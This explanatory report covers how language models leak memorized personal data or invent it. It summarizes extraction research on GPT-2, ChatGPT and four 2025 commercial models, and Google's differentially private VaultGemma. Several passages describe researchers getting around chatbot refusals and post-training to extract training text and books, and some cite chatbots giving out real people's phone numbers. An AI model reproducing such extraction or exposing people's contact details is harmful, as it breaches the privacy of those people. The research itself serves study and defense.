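# Privacy Leakage and Misinformation as Unintended Harms of Deployed AI Systems

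## How a model can repeat a private fact or invent one

Language models are computer programs that generate text and power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. People ask these chatbots about medicines, lawsuits, shops and other people. Even when nobody intends harm, an answer can expose private information about a real person, which researchers call privacy leakage, or add to misinformation by presenting a falsehood as fact.

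*Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk et al., 2023) uses "hazard" for a potential source of an adverse outcome and "harm" for the outcome itself. A wrong phone number in a model's answer is a hazard, and the harm occurs when someone dials it and a stranger's phone rings. False information is also more dangerous in an answer about politics than in creative writing.

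### Training, weights and sampling

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first stage of training, developers feed the model an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software compares these probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, to make that token slightly more probable next time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections in a network of simple processing units.

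Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, write the goal of this process as a quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. For a document made of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_{<t}$ for all the tokens before $x_t$, and $p_\theta$ for the probability that the model gives to $x_t$ given those tokens. The quantity shrinks as the model gives more probability to the exact text of the document, whether that text is a proverb or a phone number. Carlini and colleagues point out that, if the formula is taken literally, the best possible solution is to memorize what follows every opening in the training data.

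Real models are far from that solution. They retain only general patterns from most documents, and some of what they do store is what users want from them. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, completed "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA" with a correct zip code for the city. A model can store a person's home address in its weights in the same way.

After pre-training, a model goes through post-training, in which developers reward desirable answers and penalize undesirable ones. Much of the way a chatbot responds comes from this stage, including any tendency to decline a request for someone's address.

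When a user types a question, the model computes probabilities for the first token of the answer. The software picks one token, a step called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next. The software may always take the most likely token, or it may draw at random from the likely ones, which is why the same question can produce different answers. This process does not include looking anything up in a directory or checking facts.

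### What retrieval adds

A chatbot is usually more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. Web access allows retrieval, in which the system fetches web pages or files while answering and gives their text to the model along with the question. The model then predicts an answer based on all of that text, without any change to its weights. A chatbot can therefore repeat a fact that appeared online this morning, or one from an obscure document that no developer used for training.

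### One question, four outcomes

Suppose a user asks, "What is this person's phone number?"

The model may have memorized the number from its training data, in which case it assigns most of the probability to the right digits and gives the correct answer. Carlini and colleagues recovered one individual's name, email address, phone number, fax number and physical address from GPT-2. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested an open model with 6.9 billion weights on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from its training data. The model reproduced 13.6% of them exactly.

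That figure does not give the odds for the user's question, however, because Subramani and colleagues prompted the model with the words that preceded each item in the original document, and an ordinary user has only a name. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) treats recovery from a name and recovery through a generic request, such as "please list some phone numbers", as separate kinds of memorization. In tests on *Hubble* (2025), a set of models made for studying memorization, attackers inferred personal details much less accurately when they started from the name alone. Those models could also memorize one fact from a document and miss another.

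The number may instead come from a retrieved page. Novak (2026), in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, asked five chatbots for his own phone number. ChatGPT gave him one he had used for many years but had since given up. It had apparently found the number in a PDF of a public-records request he made to a US agency in 2016.

If neither the weights nor a retrieved page contains the number, the model can still produce one. It has learned what phone numbers look like, including how many digits they have and which prefixes go with which places. It spreads probability over many plausible digits, and the software picks among them repeatedly until the number is complete. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports the same behavior with dates. One model, asked three times for Kalai's birthday, gave three different wrong answers.

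The last outcome is an abstention, in which the model responds that it does not know. A refusal can look similar, but a model may decline on privacy grounds to give a number that is in its weights or on a page it has just retrieved. The other four chatbots that Novak tried all refused.

A memorized number, a retrieved one and an invented one look alike to the person who asked, because each is a string of digits in a fluent sentence. Rueda (2026) observes in *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos* that chatbots sound equally sure when they are right and when they are making something up, so users don't get the hesitation that would show a person was unsure. There are sometimes clues. ChatGPT told Novak it could not verify whether the number was still current, and a system that searches the web may show a link. The model's probabilities would be a better clue, and Carlini and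 colleagues used unusually high ones to identify memorized text, but an ordinary chat window does not display them.

Even an investigator can have trouble telling whether a model repeated a private fact or invented one. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini Flash gave out the mobile number of Fernando, a Spanish engineer, as the WhatsApp contact of an online pharmacy. ChatGPT gave the same number for a restaurant. Rueda suggests that such a number may have appeared next to a business in a model's training data, perhaps in an old advertisement. This is plausible, because two companies' products would be unlikely to produce the same random digits for two different businesses. But the coincidence would be explained just as well if both systems had retrieved the number from the same outdated web page.

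### What the terms mean

Memorization occurs when a model's weights store specific training text or facts that someone can recover. Researchers measure it in several ways, the simplest of which is to check whether a prompt makes the model reproduce the original word for word. Extraction means getting a model to output what it has memorized, and it can happen by accident. Carlini and colleagues found at least one memorized training example among 1,000 sample outputs that OpenAI had published to demonstrate GPT-3.

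Releasing memorized information can be a privacy problem even when the information is public. The person whose details GPT-2 reproduced had put them online as contact information for a software project. Carlini and colleagues judge such cases by "contextual integrity", the idea that the setting in which someone shares information creates expectations about how it will be used. On this view, a model breaches privacy when it moves a phone number from a project page into an unrelated conversation, even though anyone could have found the page.

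A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues use a narrower definition, "plausible falsehoods", and mention a common alternative that covers any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. A made-up phone number that happens to be correct is a hallucination under the alternative but not under theirs, because it is unsupported but not false.

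Misinformation is false content, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. It is also disinformation if someone makes or spreads it in order to deceive. A false number that a model hallucinates is misinformation, and it becomes disinformation only if a person uses it to mislead others.

In European Union law, personal data means information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, even if the information is wrong. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, an EU advisory body, wrote in *Opinion 4/2007 on the concept of personal data* (2007) that for information to be personal data, "it is not necessary that it be true ...". It reasoned that data protection rules already allow for incorrect information and give people a right to challenge it. The Working Party also cited a 2003 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a person's name together with a telephone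 number is undoubtedly personal data.

The opinion interpreted a 1995 directive. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has since replaced that directive, but its definition is very similar and looks fairly secure for now. In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, settled its position on a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council wants to keep the existing wording, though it still has to negotiate with the European Parliament.

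When a model invents a phone number for a real, named person, the number is both a hallucination and personal data. If the number happens to belong to someone else, the mistake affects both people, though the answer names only one of them.

### Where the harm starts

The same wrong or intrusive answer can require different fixes, depending on whether the problem began in the model's weights, the retrieved text or the product around the model.

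Private data is hardest to remove from a model's weights. A developer cannot delete a phone number from them like a row in a spreadsheet, because no single weight holds it. Subramani and colleagues recommend filtering and anonymizing the data before training. The problem is worse for models with downloadable weights, because the developer cannot recall copies that people already have.

Retrieved text is easier to deal with, at least in principle, because the owner of a page can take it down or the company that runs the chatbot can block it. Removing Novak's old PDF from the web would stop a chatbot from retrieving that copy, but it would not remove any copy of the number from a model's weights.

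The product around a model, including its chat logs, sharing buttons, databases and privacy settings, can leak private data even when the model generates no text. In January 2025, security researchers found an open database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, with more than a million lines of logs that included users' chats. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) lists this among incidents in which the model is "not directly involved". It contrasts these with incidents in which a model acts as a data store for its training text or as a search engine that gathers scattered facts about someone.

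Mireshghallah and Li think that researchers focus too much on model weights. Of the AI privacy research they surveyed, 48.4% concerned the leakage of training data, while very little examined exposure through agents and search tools. Their complaint about neglect seems fair, but their claim that training text poses no significant risk if it appeared fewer than four times is harder to accept. Carlini and colleagues extracted personal details that were in only one training document, although a string can occur many times within a single document.

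Most leaks and falsehoods are accidents, but some people cause them deliberately, and not always for bad reasons. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) induced leaks to find out how much training data a commercial chatbot would reveal.

| | Nobody set out to cause it | Someone set out to cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | Users of the chatbot Grok press a share button, and more than 370,000 conversations become searchable on the web (Mireshghallah and Li) | Researchers spend $200 on queries and recover over 10,000 passages of ChatGPT's training text (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*) |
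| Falsehood | Three language models give three wrong titles for a researcher's dissertation (Kalai and colleagues) | Scammers put fake customer-service numbers online, and Google's AI summaries display them (Rueda) |

Some cases belong in more than one cell. Giving Fernando's number to the pharmacy's customer was both a false answer and a leak of his real contact details. The scammers behind the fake customer-service numbers meant to deceive people, but Google did not.

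### Documents published with a model

Developers may describe such problems in a model card or a system card. A model card is a short published document on a model's purpose, data, test results and limits. A system card is a longer published report on the tests and safeguards of a released AI system. A training-data summary is a developer's published description of the kinds and sources of data used to train a model.

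## Extracting training text from GPT-2, ChatGPT and later models

To find out what a model has memorized, researchers have it generate text and compare the output with its training data. The comparison is usually the hard part, because most developers keep their training data secret and a model can invent a convincing email address. Between 2020 and 2026, researchers moved from testing GPT-2, which anyone could download, to testing commercial chatbots with safeguards against this kind of leak.

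### GPT-2

Carlini and colleagues chose GPT-2 partly to avoid harming anyone, since OpenAI had trained it on public web pages. The largest version has 1.5 billion weights and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 is free to download, so the researchers paid no query fees to generate hundreds of thousands of passages. They picked out 1,800 that looked memorized. OpenAI had not released the training data, so GPT-2's developers searched it for the 1,800 passages and found 604, about a third. The search accepted close matches as well as exact ones, so a few of the 604 may be false positives.

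Most of the recovered text was harmless, such as news headlines, error logs and software licenses. But 46 passages from non-news sources named individuals, and 32 contained contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses. One passage included the usernames of six people from an online chat that appeared in a single training document. GPT-2 also reproduced some text that was no longer on the web pages it came from.

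GPT-2 also joined unrelated fragments that it had memorized from real documents. It generated a news article about the real murder of a woman in 2013 but falsely named one of the victims of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the killer.

The 604 passages are a minimum, because how much a model reproduces depends heavily on the prompt. GPT-2 continued pi correctly for 25 digits after one prompt and for 799 digits after a slightly more descriptive one. A failed attempt to extract a passage therefore does not show that it is absent from the model's weights.

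### The standard test and its blind spot

Researchers can avoid much of this guesswork if they have the training data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested the four models of the GPT-Neo family, which range from 125 million weights to 6 billion in GPT-J. The models were trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte collection of text. The researchers gave each model the beginning of a passage from the Pile and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly.

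They define a string $s$ as extractable with $k$ tokens of context if the training data contains some $k$-token string $p$ followed directly by $s$, and the model produces $s$ when it receives $p$ and always picks the most likely next token. For example, if the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model completes the first four words with that number, the number is extractable with four words of context.

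*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes what has become the standard extraction test. Researchers take 100 tokens of known training text, prompt the model with the first 50, and check whether it reproduces the other 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is roughly 25 to 40 words, too long for a match to be a coincidence unless the text is very predictable.

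Carlini and Lee's team estimated that running even this simple test on the whole Pile with GPT-J would take one processor more than 30 years, so they tested samples of about 50,000 passages, which took a few hours. They concluded from a random sample that GPT-J had memorized at least 1% of the Pile.

The test has a blind spot, however, because it looks at only one answer. Chatbots often draw at random from the likely tokens, and users can ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore ask how likely a passage is to appear at least once in $n$ tries. They call it $(n, p)$-discoverably extractable if that probability is at least $p$. If the chance of an exact match on a single try is $p_z$, the chance of failing $n$ times in a row is $(1-p_z)^n$, and the condition becomes

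$$1-(1-p_z)^n \ge p$$

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) rearranges this to give the number of queries needed:

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of reproducing a passage each time it is prompted with the passage's opening. Over 1,000 such queries, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, and about 3,000 queries raise it to 95%. A popular chatbot handles far more than 3,000 queries, though very few will contain the right opening. The standard test would still score the passage as not memorized if just one of its 50 tokens was the model's second most likely token.

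Short strings need more caution because a model can produce them partly by luck. If a model has memorized the first seven digits of a ten-digit phone number and generates the last three at random, its chance of getting the number right is also one in 1,000. So 1,000 queries have a 63% chance of producing the real number at least once, although the model never stored the last three digits. Luck of this kind is not a serious explanation for a long passage of ordinary text.

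Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, measure how close a model comes to reproducing a passage by counting the tokens, $k$ out of $n$, that are not the model's first choice. The standard test counts only passages with $k=0$ as memorized, so a single such token is enough to exclude a passage. Chen and Shokri find that about 90% of training sequences are partly memorized by their measure. They also recover some ten-token continuations in which one or two tokens are not the first choice, by comparing the model's probabilities with those of a second model. This comparison requires access to token probabilities, which some developers sell through their APIs.

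The 90% figure is easy to misread because a low $k$ in ordinary prose is weak evidence of memorization. English is predictable enough that a good model will rank many of the right words first even in a sentence it has never seen. A low $k$ is much stronger evidence when the text is an identity number, because general knowledge of language doesn't help predict the next digit.

### Size, repetition and longer prompts

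Carlini and colleagues found that, within the GPT-Neo family, a tenfold increase in the number of weights raised the share of test passages a model reproduced by 19 percentage points, or about six points per doubling. The sample deliberately included many heavily repeated passages, so the trend with model size is more informative than the share reproduced by any one model.

Larger models are also generally better at prediction, so the researchers needed to rule out good guessing. They gave the same passages to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed were predictable, such as number sequences and common phrases. The gap between the two models is hard to explain without memorization. More weights give a model more room to store the details of particular documents. The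 smaller GPT-Neo models tended to continue a passage on the right theme but in the wrong words.

Repetition makes memorization more likely because each copy of a passage adds its own term to the quantity that training reduces, so 100 copies push the weights toward the exact wording 100 times. This effect can be strong. In the earlier GPT-2 experiment by Carlini and colleagues, one training document listed web links, some of them many times. The largest GPT-2 reproduced every link in the comparison that occurred at least 33 times, but the smallest version reproduced none under the same conditions.

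The third influence is prompt length. On a set of test passages weighted toward repeated text, GPT-J completed 33% when given 50 tokens of the original and 65% when given 450. A short opening could lead into many different documents, whereas a long one may fit only one. Ordinary users are therefore less likely to extract memorized text by accident, but auditors without the training data will miss text that emerges only after a long and exact opening.

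Repetition is the easiest of the three for a developer to change. Carlini and colleagues compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the same collection of web pages with and without its duplicates. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original collection, the model trained on the full data reproduced 3.6%, while a model trained after every repeated 50-token string was removed reproduced 1.2%. Deduplication helped only for passages with up to about 100 copies, probably because it missed near-copies, such as pages with a different date or menu.

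A filter that removes repeated 50-token strings can miss repeated contact details. A phone number is much shorter than 50 tokens, so two pages that give the same number in different sentences will both stay in the training data. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on the influence of any one training record, also protects a fact less when many records contain it.

Careful data preparation may reduce memorization more than these figures suggest. The OPT models were trained on a deduplicated dataset that overlapped with the Pile, and the 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorized a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, which has 125 million parameters. But OPT's developers had also added and removed data sources, so Carlini and colleagues could not tell whether deduplication had reduced memorization or OPT had been trained on less of the Pile's text.

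### ChatGPT

Commercial chatbots are harder to test. After post-training, a chatbot tends to answer a prompt instead of continuing it like a document, and outsiders cannot search ChatGPT's training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Milad Nasr and colleagues worked around the lack of access by combining public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte dataset. They assumed that OpenAI had used many of the same pages.

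They counted a passage as memorized if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched this dataset exactly. They chose that threshold by looking at news articles too new to be in the largest public training sets. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that number to be safe.

At first, only 0.02% of the tokens generated by ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 Turbo, belonged to memorized passages, compared with about 0.85% for a similar OpenAI model that did not use the chat format. The rate rose 150-fold when the researchers found a way around ChatGPT's post-training. Queries costing $200 yielded more than 10,000 passages, including parts of novels, whole poems, computer code, research abstracts and a person's email signature with contact details. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, ran to more than 4,000 characters.

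The team examined 15,000 outputs for personal data and judged that 16.9% contained memorized examples. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal data, 85.8% contained real personal data. These rates are high, but they describe outputs that researchers obtained by defeating the safeguards, not everyday conversations. The check was also fairly lenient. It covered names and birthdays as well as phone numbers and addresses, and a short string can appear in nine terabytes of text without being the source of the model's output.

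The automatic check probably missed many longer memorized passages. When the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 of them, but only 70 had matches in their dataset. They estimated that ChatGPT had memorized at least 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences and suggested that the true number could be in the hundreds of millions. The larger figure is closer to an educated guess than a measurement because it assumes that ChatGPT would keep yielding new text at the rate GPT-J did.

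In a smaller experiment, the researchers ran a version of the standard test on ChatGPT, using the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them exactly. It had already produced every one of those passages, so the low score reflected how it responds and not what its weights stored. This is the most useful result for judging later models, because a low memorization rate published for a chat model may also understate how much training text the model has stored.

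The researchers told OpenAI about the problem in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. Their method did not work on the other commercial models they tried. But a later version of the work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports two methods that undo post-training and recover thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models. Post-training had made leaks rarer in normal use but had not removed the memorized text.

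### Whole books from four chatbots' models

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether commercial models would reproduce much longer texts. In August and September 2025, they tried to extract 13 books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They supplied a short passage from the start of each book, and the model had to produce the rest.

The researchers had copies of the books but could not see the companies' training data, so they counted a passage as a match only if at least 100 words agreed almost exactly and in the right order. As a control, they also tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs. None of the models could continue even its opening.

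The best-known result concerns *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the main run | Longest matching passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | 821 words |

Gemini and Grok complied with the initial request, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers had worked around their refusals. GPT-4.1 then refused to continue after the first chapter. It produced more of the book when the researchers started again from later chapters, so the 4% reflects where GPT-4.1 refused more than how much it had memorized. The researchers tuned their settings separately for each model and warn against using the results to rank the models.

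*Harry Potter* was also atypical. Most attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book, and the researchers had mainly chosen titles that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorized heavily. The method failed on all four models for *The Duchess War*, a less famous novel.

When extraction failed, the models often kept generating text. GPT-4.1 reproduced no passage of *A Game of Thrones* long enough to count as extracted, but it generated scenes with the right characters in similar situations. Someone without the book could easily have mistaken these scenes for the original. The same confusion is more serious with personal data, which the experiment did not look for.

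### Real contact details and invented ones

Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, counted real contact details separately from invented ones. They tested seven open models, with 70 million to 6 billion weights, all trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes a large collection of emails from the US energy company Enron. They listed 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers that appear in both the original emails and the Pile's copy, and counted a generated string as verified only if it was on this list.

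For every 5,000 prompts, GPT-J generated an average of 4,963 distinct strings in the form of an email address, of which 374 (7.5%) were verified Enron addresses. With prompts from an earlier study, a smaller GPT-Neo model produced 1,632 such strings (27 verified) and 939 apparent phone numbers (15 verified). The earlier study had reported 245 email addresses from the same model without separating real addresses from invented ones. The experiments produced 315,000 outputs in total and took 45.5 hours on two ordinary data-center processors.

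Verified counts can be too low or too high. A real address from elsewhere in the Pile would not be on the Enron list, so the count misses it. A model that has learned the pattern first.last@enron.com can also produce a real employee's address by combining two common names. Makhlouf and colleagues count this as a leak too, because it exposes a real person's contact details. That is reasonable from the employee's point of view, but it makes the count a less exact measure of memorization.

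These results differ widely from the 85.8% for ChatGPT. The two teams defined and checked personal data differently, but the kind of output probably matters too. ChatGPT often reproduced whole passages of training text, including any contact details in them. The smaller GPT-Neo completed sentences that called for an email address, and it could write a plausible one even if it hadn't memorized any.

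In the Pythia family, where the models differ only in size, the number of verified addresses per run rose as expected, from 1 for the smallest model to 263 for one with 1.4 billion weights. The larger model also invented more addresses, but the verified share of all address-like strings still rose from 0.3% to 4.1%.

Repetition had an even clearer effect. The researchers pooled all their runs and counted how many of the listed details had come out at least once. These are some of the groups they compared:

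| Occurrences in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 (0.3%) | 135 of 8,566 (1.6%) |
| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 (0.7%) | 245 of 8,238 (3.0%) |
| At least 50 (emails) or 46 (phones) | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

The top two rows cover details with fewer than four occurrences, which Mireshghallah and Li dismissed as a risk. The risk is low but not zero, and 1.6% of a large population is still many people. However, the table cannot distinguish memorized numbers from lucky guesses, and some of these recoveries may be guesses because phone numbers in one office often share their first digits, just as email addresses share a pattern.

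### From famous books to private facts

The book experiment shows that commercial models from 2025 still stored long passages of training text and that their safeguards did not reliably prevent extraction. It does not show that the models would reveal a given person's phone number, which may appear on only one page with one line of text around it. A famous novel, by contrast, appears in many copies and is quoted all over the web. Each recovered page also becomes part of the prompt for the next one, so the model always has plenty of context.

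Some private facts, however, occur often in training data. An email signature appears in every message and quoted reply, which is how an ordinary Enron employee's phone number could occur dozens of times. A plumber's mobile number may also be in many business directories. On this evidence, such people are much more exposed than someone whose number appears once in an old forum post, even if they all consider their numbers private.

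Results from older open models are difficult to extrapolate to current commercial models. The current models are much larger, and *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* found that models trained for longer tend to memorize more. Both facts suggest more leakage. Better deduplication, filters for personal data and refusals should reduce it, but outsiders can seldom tell how well a company has applied them. The percentages from GPT-J are therefore not reliable estimates for a chatbot in 2026, though repeated details very likely remain at greater risk than rare ones.

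Extraction also depends on how closely a user's prompt resembles the original document. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) took 16,700 email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles from English web pages in the Pile. They translated the text that preceded each one into Italian, Spanish, French and German, then gave it to seven open models with at most 7 billion weights. The models still revealed some of the contact details, so a safeguard that works only in English would miss these leaks. Models with stronger multilingual abilities revealed a larger share of what they had leaked in English.

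But the success rate dropped sharply when Nazare and colleagues paraphrased the text, even in English. Like the *Hubble* results, this suggests that ordinary users are much less likely to extract a memorized number than the researchers were in these experiments.

That October 2026 study is the newest of these experiments, but it used small open models. The most recent commercial models tested in the series date from 2025. Ahmed and colleagues reported that their method still worked on some of the four systems in December 2025. For private facts in today's leading models, verification is as much of a problem as access. An outsider can compare 100 words of a novel with a printed copy but has no similar way to tell where a correct phone number came from. A developer could resolve much of this uncertainty by searching its own training data for the contact details its model produces, as Makhlouf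 and colleagues did with the Enron emails.

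## VaultGemma, a model trained with a limit on memorization

Deduplication, filters and refusals make leaks rarer, but a developer who relies on them cannot say how likely the remaining leaks are. Differential privacy limits the influence of any one training record, which lets a developer set an upper limit on that likelihood. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, an open model with 1 billion weights. In the announcement post, Sinha and McKenna (2025) called it the largest open model pre-trained entirely with differential privacy.

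### The definition

Imagine that Google trained the model twice, on two datasets that were identical except for a single record. If both runs were about equally likely to produce any given result, nobody could learn much about that record by studying the finished model. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, give the standard definition. A training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if

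$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

for every pair of datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in exactly one record, and for every set $S$ of possible results. $M(D)$ is the model that comes out of training on $D$. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce different models, and $\Pr$ is the probability over those choices. $S$ could be all the models that answer a certain prompt with a certain phone number. The number $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) sets how far apart the two probabilities may be, with smaller values meaning more privacy, and $e$ is about 2.718. The last term, $\delta$ (delta), is a small extra allowance.

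VaultGemma has an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of at most $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. Suppose a model trained without a particular record has a one-in-a-million chance of producing someone's phone number by luck. Including the record can multiply that chance by at most $e^2$, raising it to about 7.4 in a million, and $\delta$ can add at most about 0.0001 in a million.

This limit applies to the weights themselves, so it holds whether an attacker prompts the model 1,000 times or inspects every weight. An attack's chance of success when the record is in the training data is at most 7.4 times its chance when the record is left out, plus $\delta$. Refusals provide no comparable guarantee, as the extraction of whole books from commercial models showed.

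The limit is much weaker for facts that are easy to guess. If a model would give the right answer 20% of the time without the record, multiplying by 7.4 gives more than 100%, which sets no limit. Swapping the roles of $D$ and $D'$ lowers the limit to about 89%. An $\varepsilon$ of 2 therefore guarantees strong protection for a ten-digit number but very little for a fact such as whether someone is married.

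### Clipping, noise and accounting

In ordinary training, the software computes a gradient for each example in a batch. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that describes how to change the weights so that the model predicts that example better. The software then adjusts the weights using the average of these gradients. An unusual record can have a very large gradient and so leave a recognizable mark on the weights.

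The private version, known as DP-SGD, replaces the plain average with

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \sigma C z\right)$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$, $\lVert g_i \rVert$ is its length, and $B$ is the expected number of examples in a batch. The software first clips the gradients, shrinking any longer than $C$ to length $C$, so no example can shift the sum by more than $C$. It then adds noise using $z$, which contains one random draw from a bell curve for each weight. The noise multiplier $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise relative to $C$.

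VaultGemma's noise multiplier was about 0.61, which on its own would not hide a record very well. Much of the protection comes from randomly including each record at each step with a small fixed probability, so an attacker cannot know which steps a given record influenced. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025), Google's technical report, gives an expected batch of 517,989 records, 100,000 steps and a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. On those figures, a record had roughly a one-in-24,500 chance of entering any given batch and took part in about four steps on average.

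Each step still reveals a little about the training data. A program called a privacy accountant combines the privacy losses from all the steps into one total, using the noise multiplier, the batch size, the number of records and the number of steps. Developers usually choose $\varepsilon$ first and then calculate how much noise they need.

The total is valid only if the software draws its batches the way the accountant assumes. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, point out that most implementations shuffle the data but report an $\varepsilon$ calculated for independent random sampling, although shuffling can give weaker protection. Google's team avoided this mismatch by sampling records at random. It then padded or trimmed the batches to a fixed size and included that step in the accounting.

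### What happened when Google tested it

The team ran the standard memorization test on about a million samples of the training data. It also counted near-copies, in which up to 10% of the continuation differed. It detected no exact copies or near-copies in VaultGemma, but it detected some memorization in every other Gemma model it compared.

This result fits the theory but adds only limited support. The sample was a tiny part of the data, and a test of 50-token passages can easily miss a phone number. The team had also filtered out some personal information before training. The mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence because it holds for every record, including untested ones.

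### Five copies of the same fact

A record in VaultGemma's training data is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The software split long documents into several sequences and combined short documents into one, so a sequence may contain part of a report or several unrelated web pages.

Now suppose that a phone number appears in five sequences. To compare a model trained on all five with one trained on none, we have to apply the definition five times, removing one sequence at each step. Every step multiplies the limit by $e^2$, which gives

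$$e^{2 \times 5} = e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$$

The one-in-a-million chance may now rise to about 2.2%. The $\delta$ terms grow too, but they still add less than one in a million.

VaultGemma's training data contained this kind of repetition. Google sampled documents from its better sources more often, up to seven times each, and the guarantee treats the copies as separate records. With seven copies, the factor is $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, so the guarantee no longer puts a useful limit on a one-in-a-million chance. Google notes that it sampled documents from most sources fewer than three times.

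So the guarantee is weakest for frequently repeated details, which ordinary models also leak most. But the calculation gives an upper limit, and the actual risk may be far below it. Noise also makes repeated facts harder to learn. For *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places, in 15 passes over the data. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. With $\varepsilon$ at 13 or below, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. VaultGemma's huge batches dilute the noise much more, so it can learn common facts. Sinha and McKenna write that it essentially does not know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many.

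### Records and people

That behavior would be ideal if private facts were always rare, but *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) gives several examples of private facts that are repeated often. Employees may send each other a company credit card number many times, but it is still private. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of confidential financial documents, for over a year before they published anything. Deduplication would not have solved the problem, because their messages discussed the same secret in different words.

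One answer is to protect all of a person's text as a single record. Sinha and McKenna say this would be better when developers can tell which data belongs to which user, but on the open web they usually can't. Even if developers knew who wrote everything, some private information would remain unprotected, because people write about each other. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* describes an Enron employee who emailed his wife's Social Security number to a colleague. Protecting everything the wife wrote would not protect the number, because it is in her husband's email. If the colleague then forwarded that email, protecting the husband's text would not be enough either.

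VaultGemma's guarantee is close to what a person would want if their phone number appears on only one obscure page, but it offers very little to a plumber whose number is listed in many business directories.

### The cost in accuracy

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest GPT-2, from 2019. These are four of the benchmarks:

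| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | Not given |
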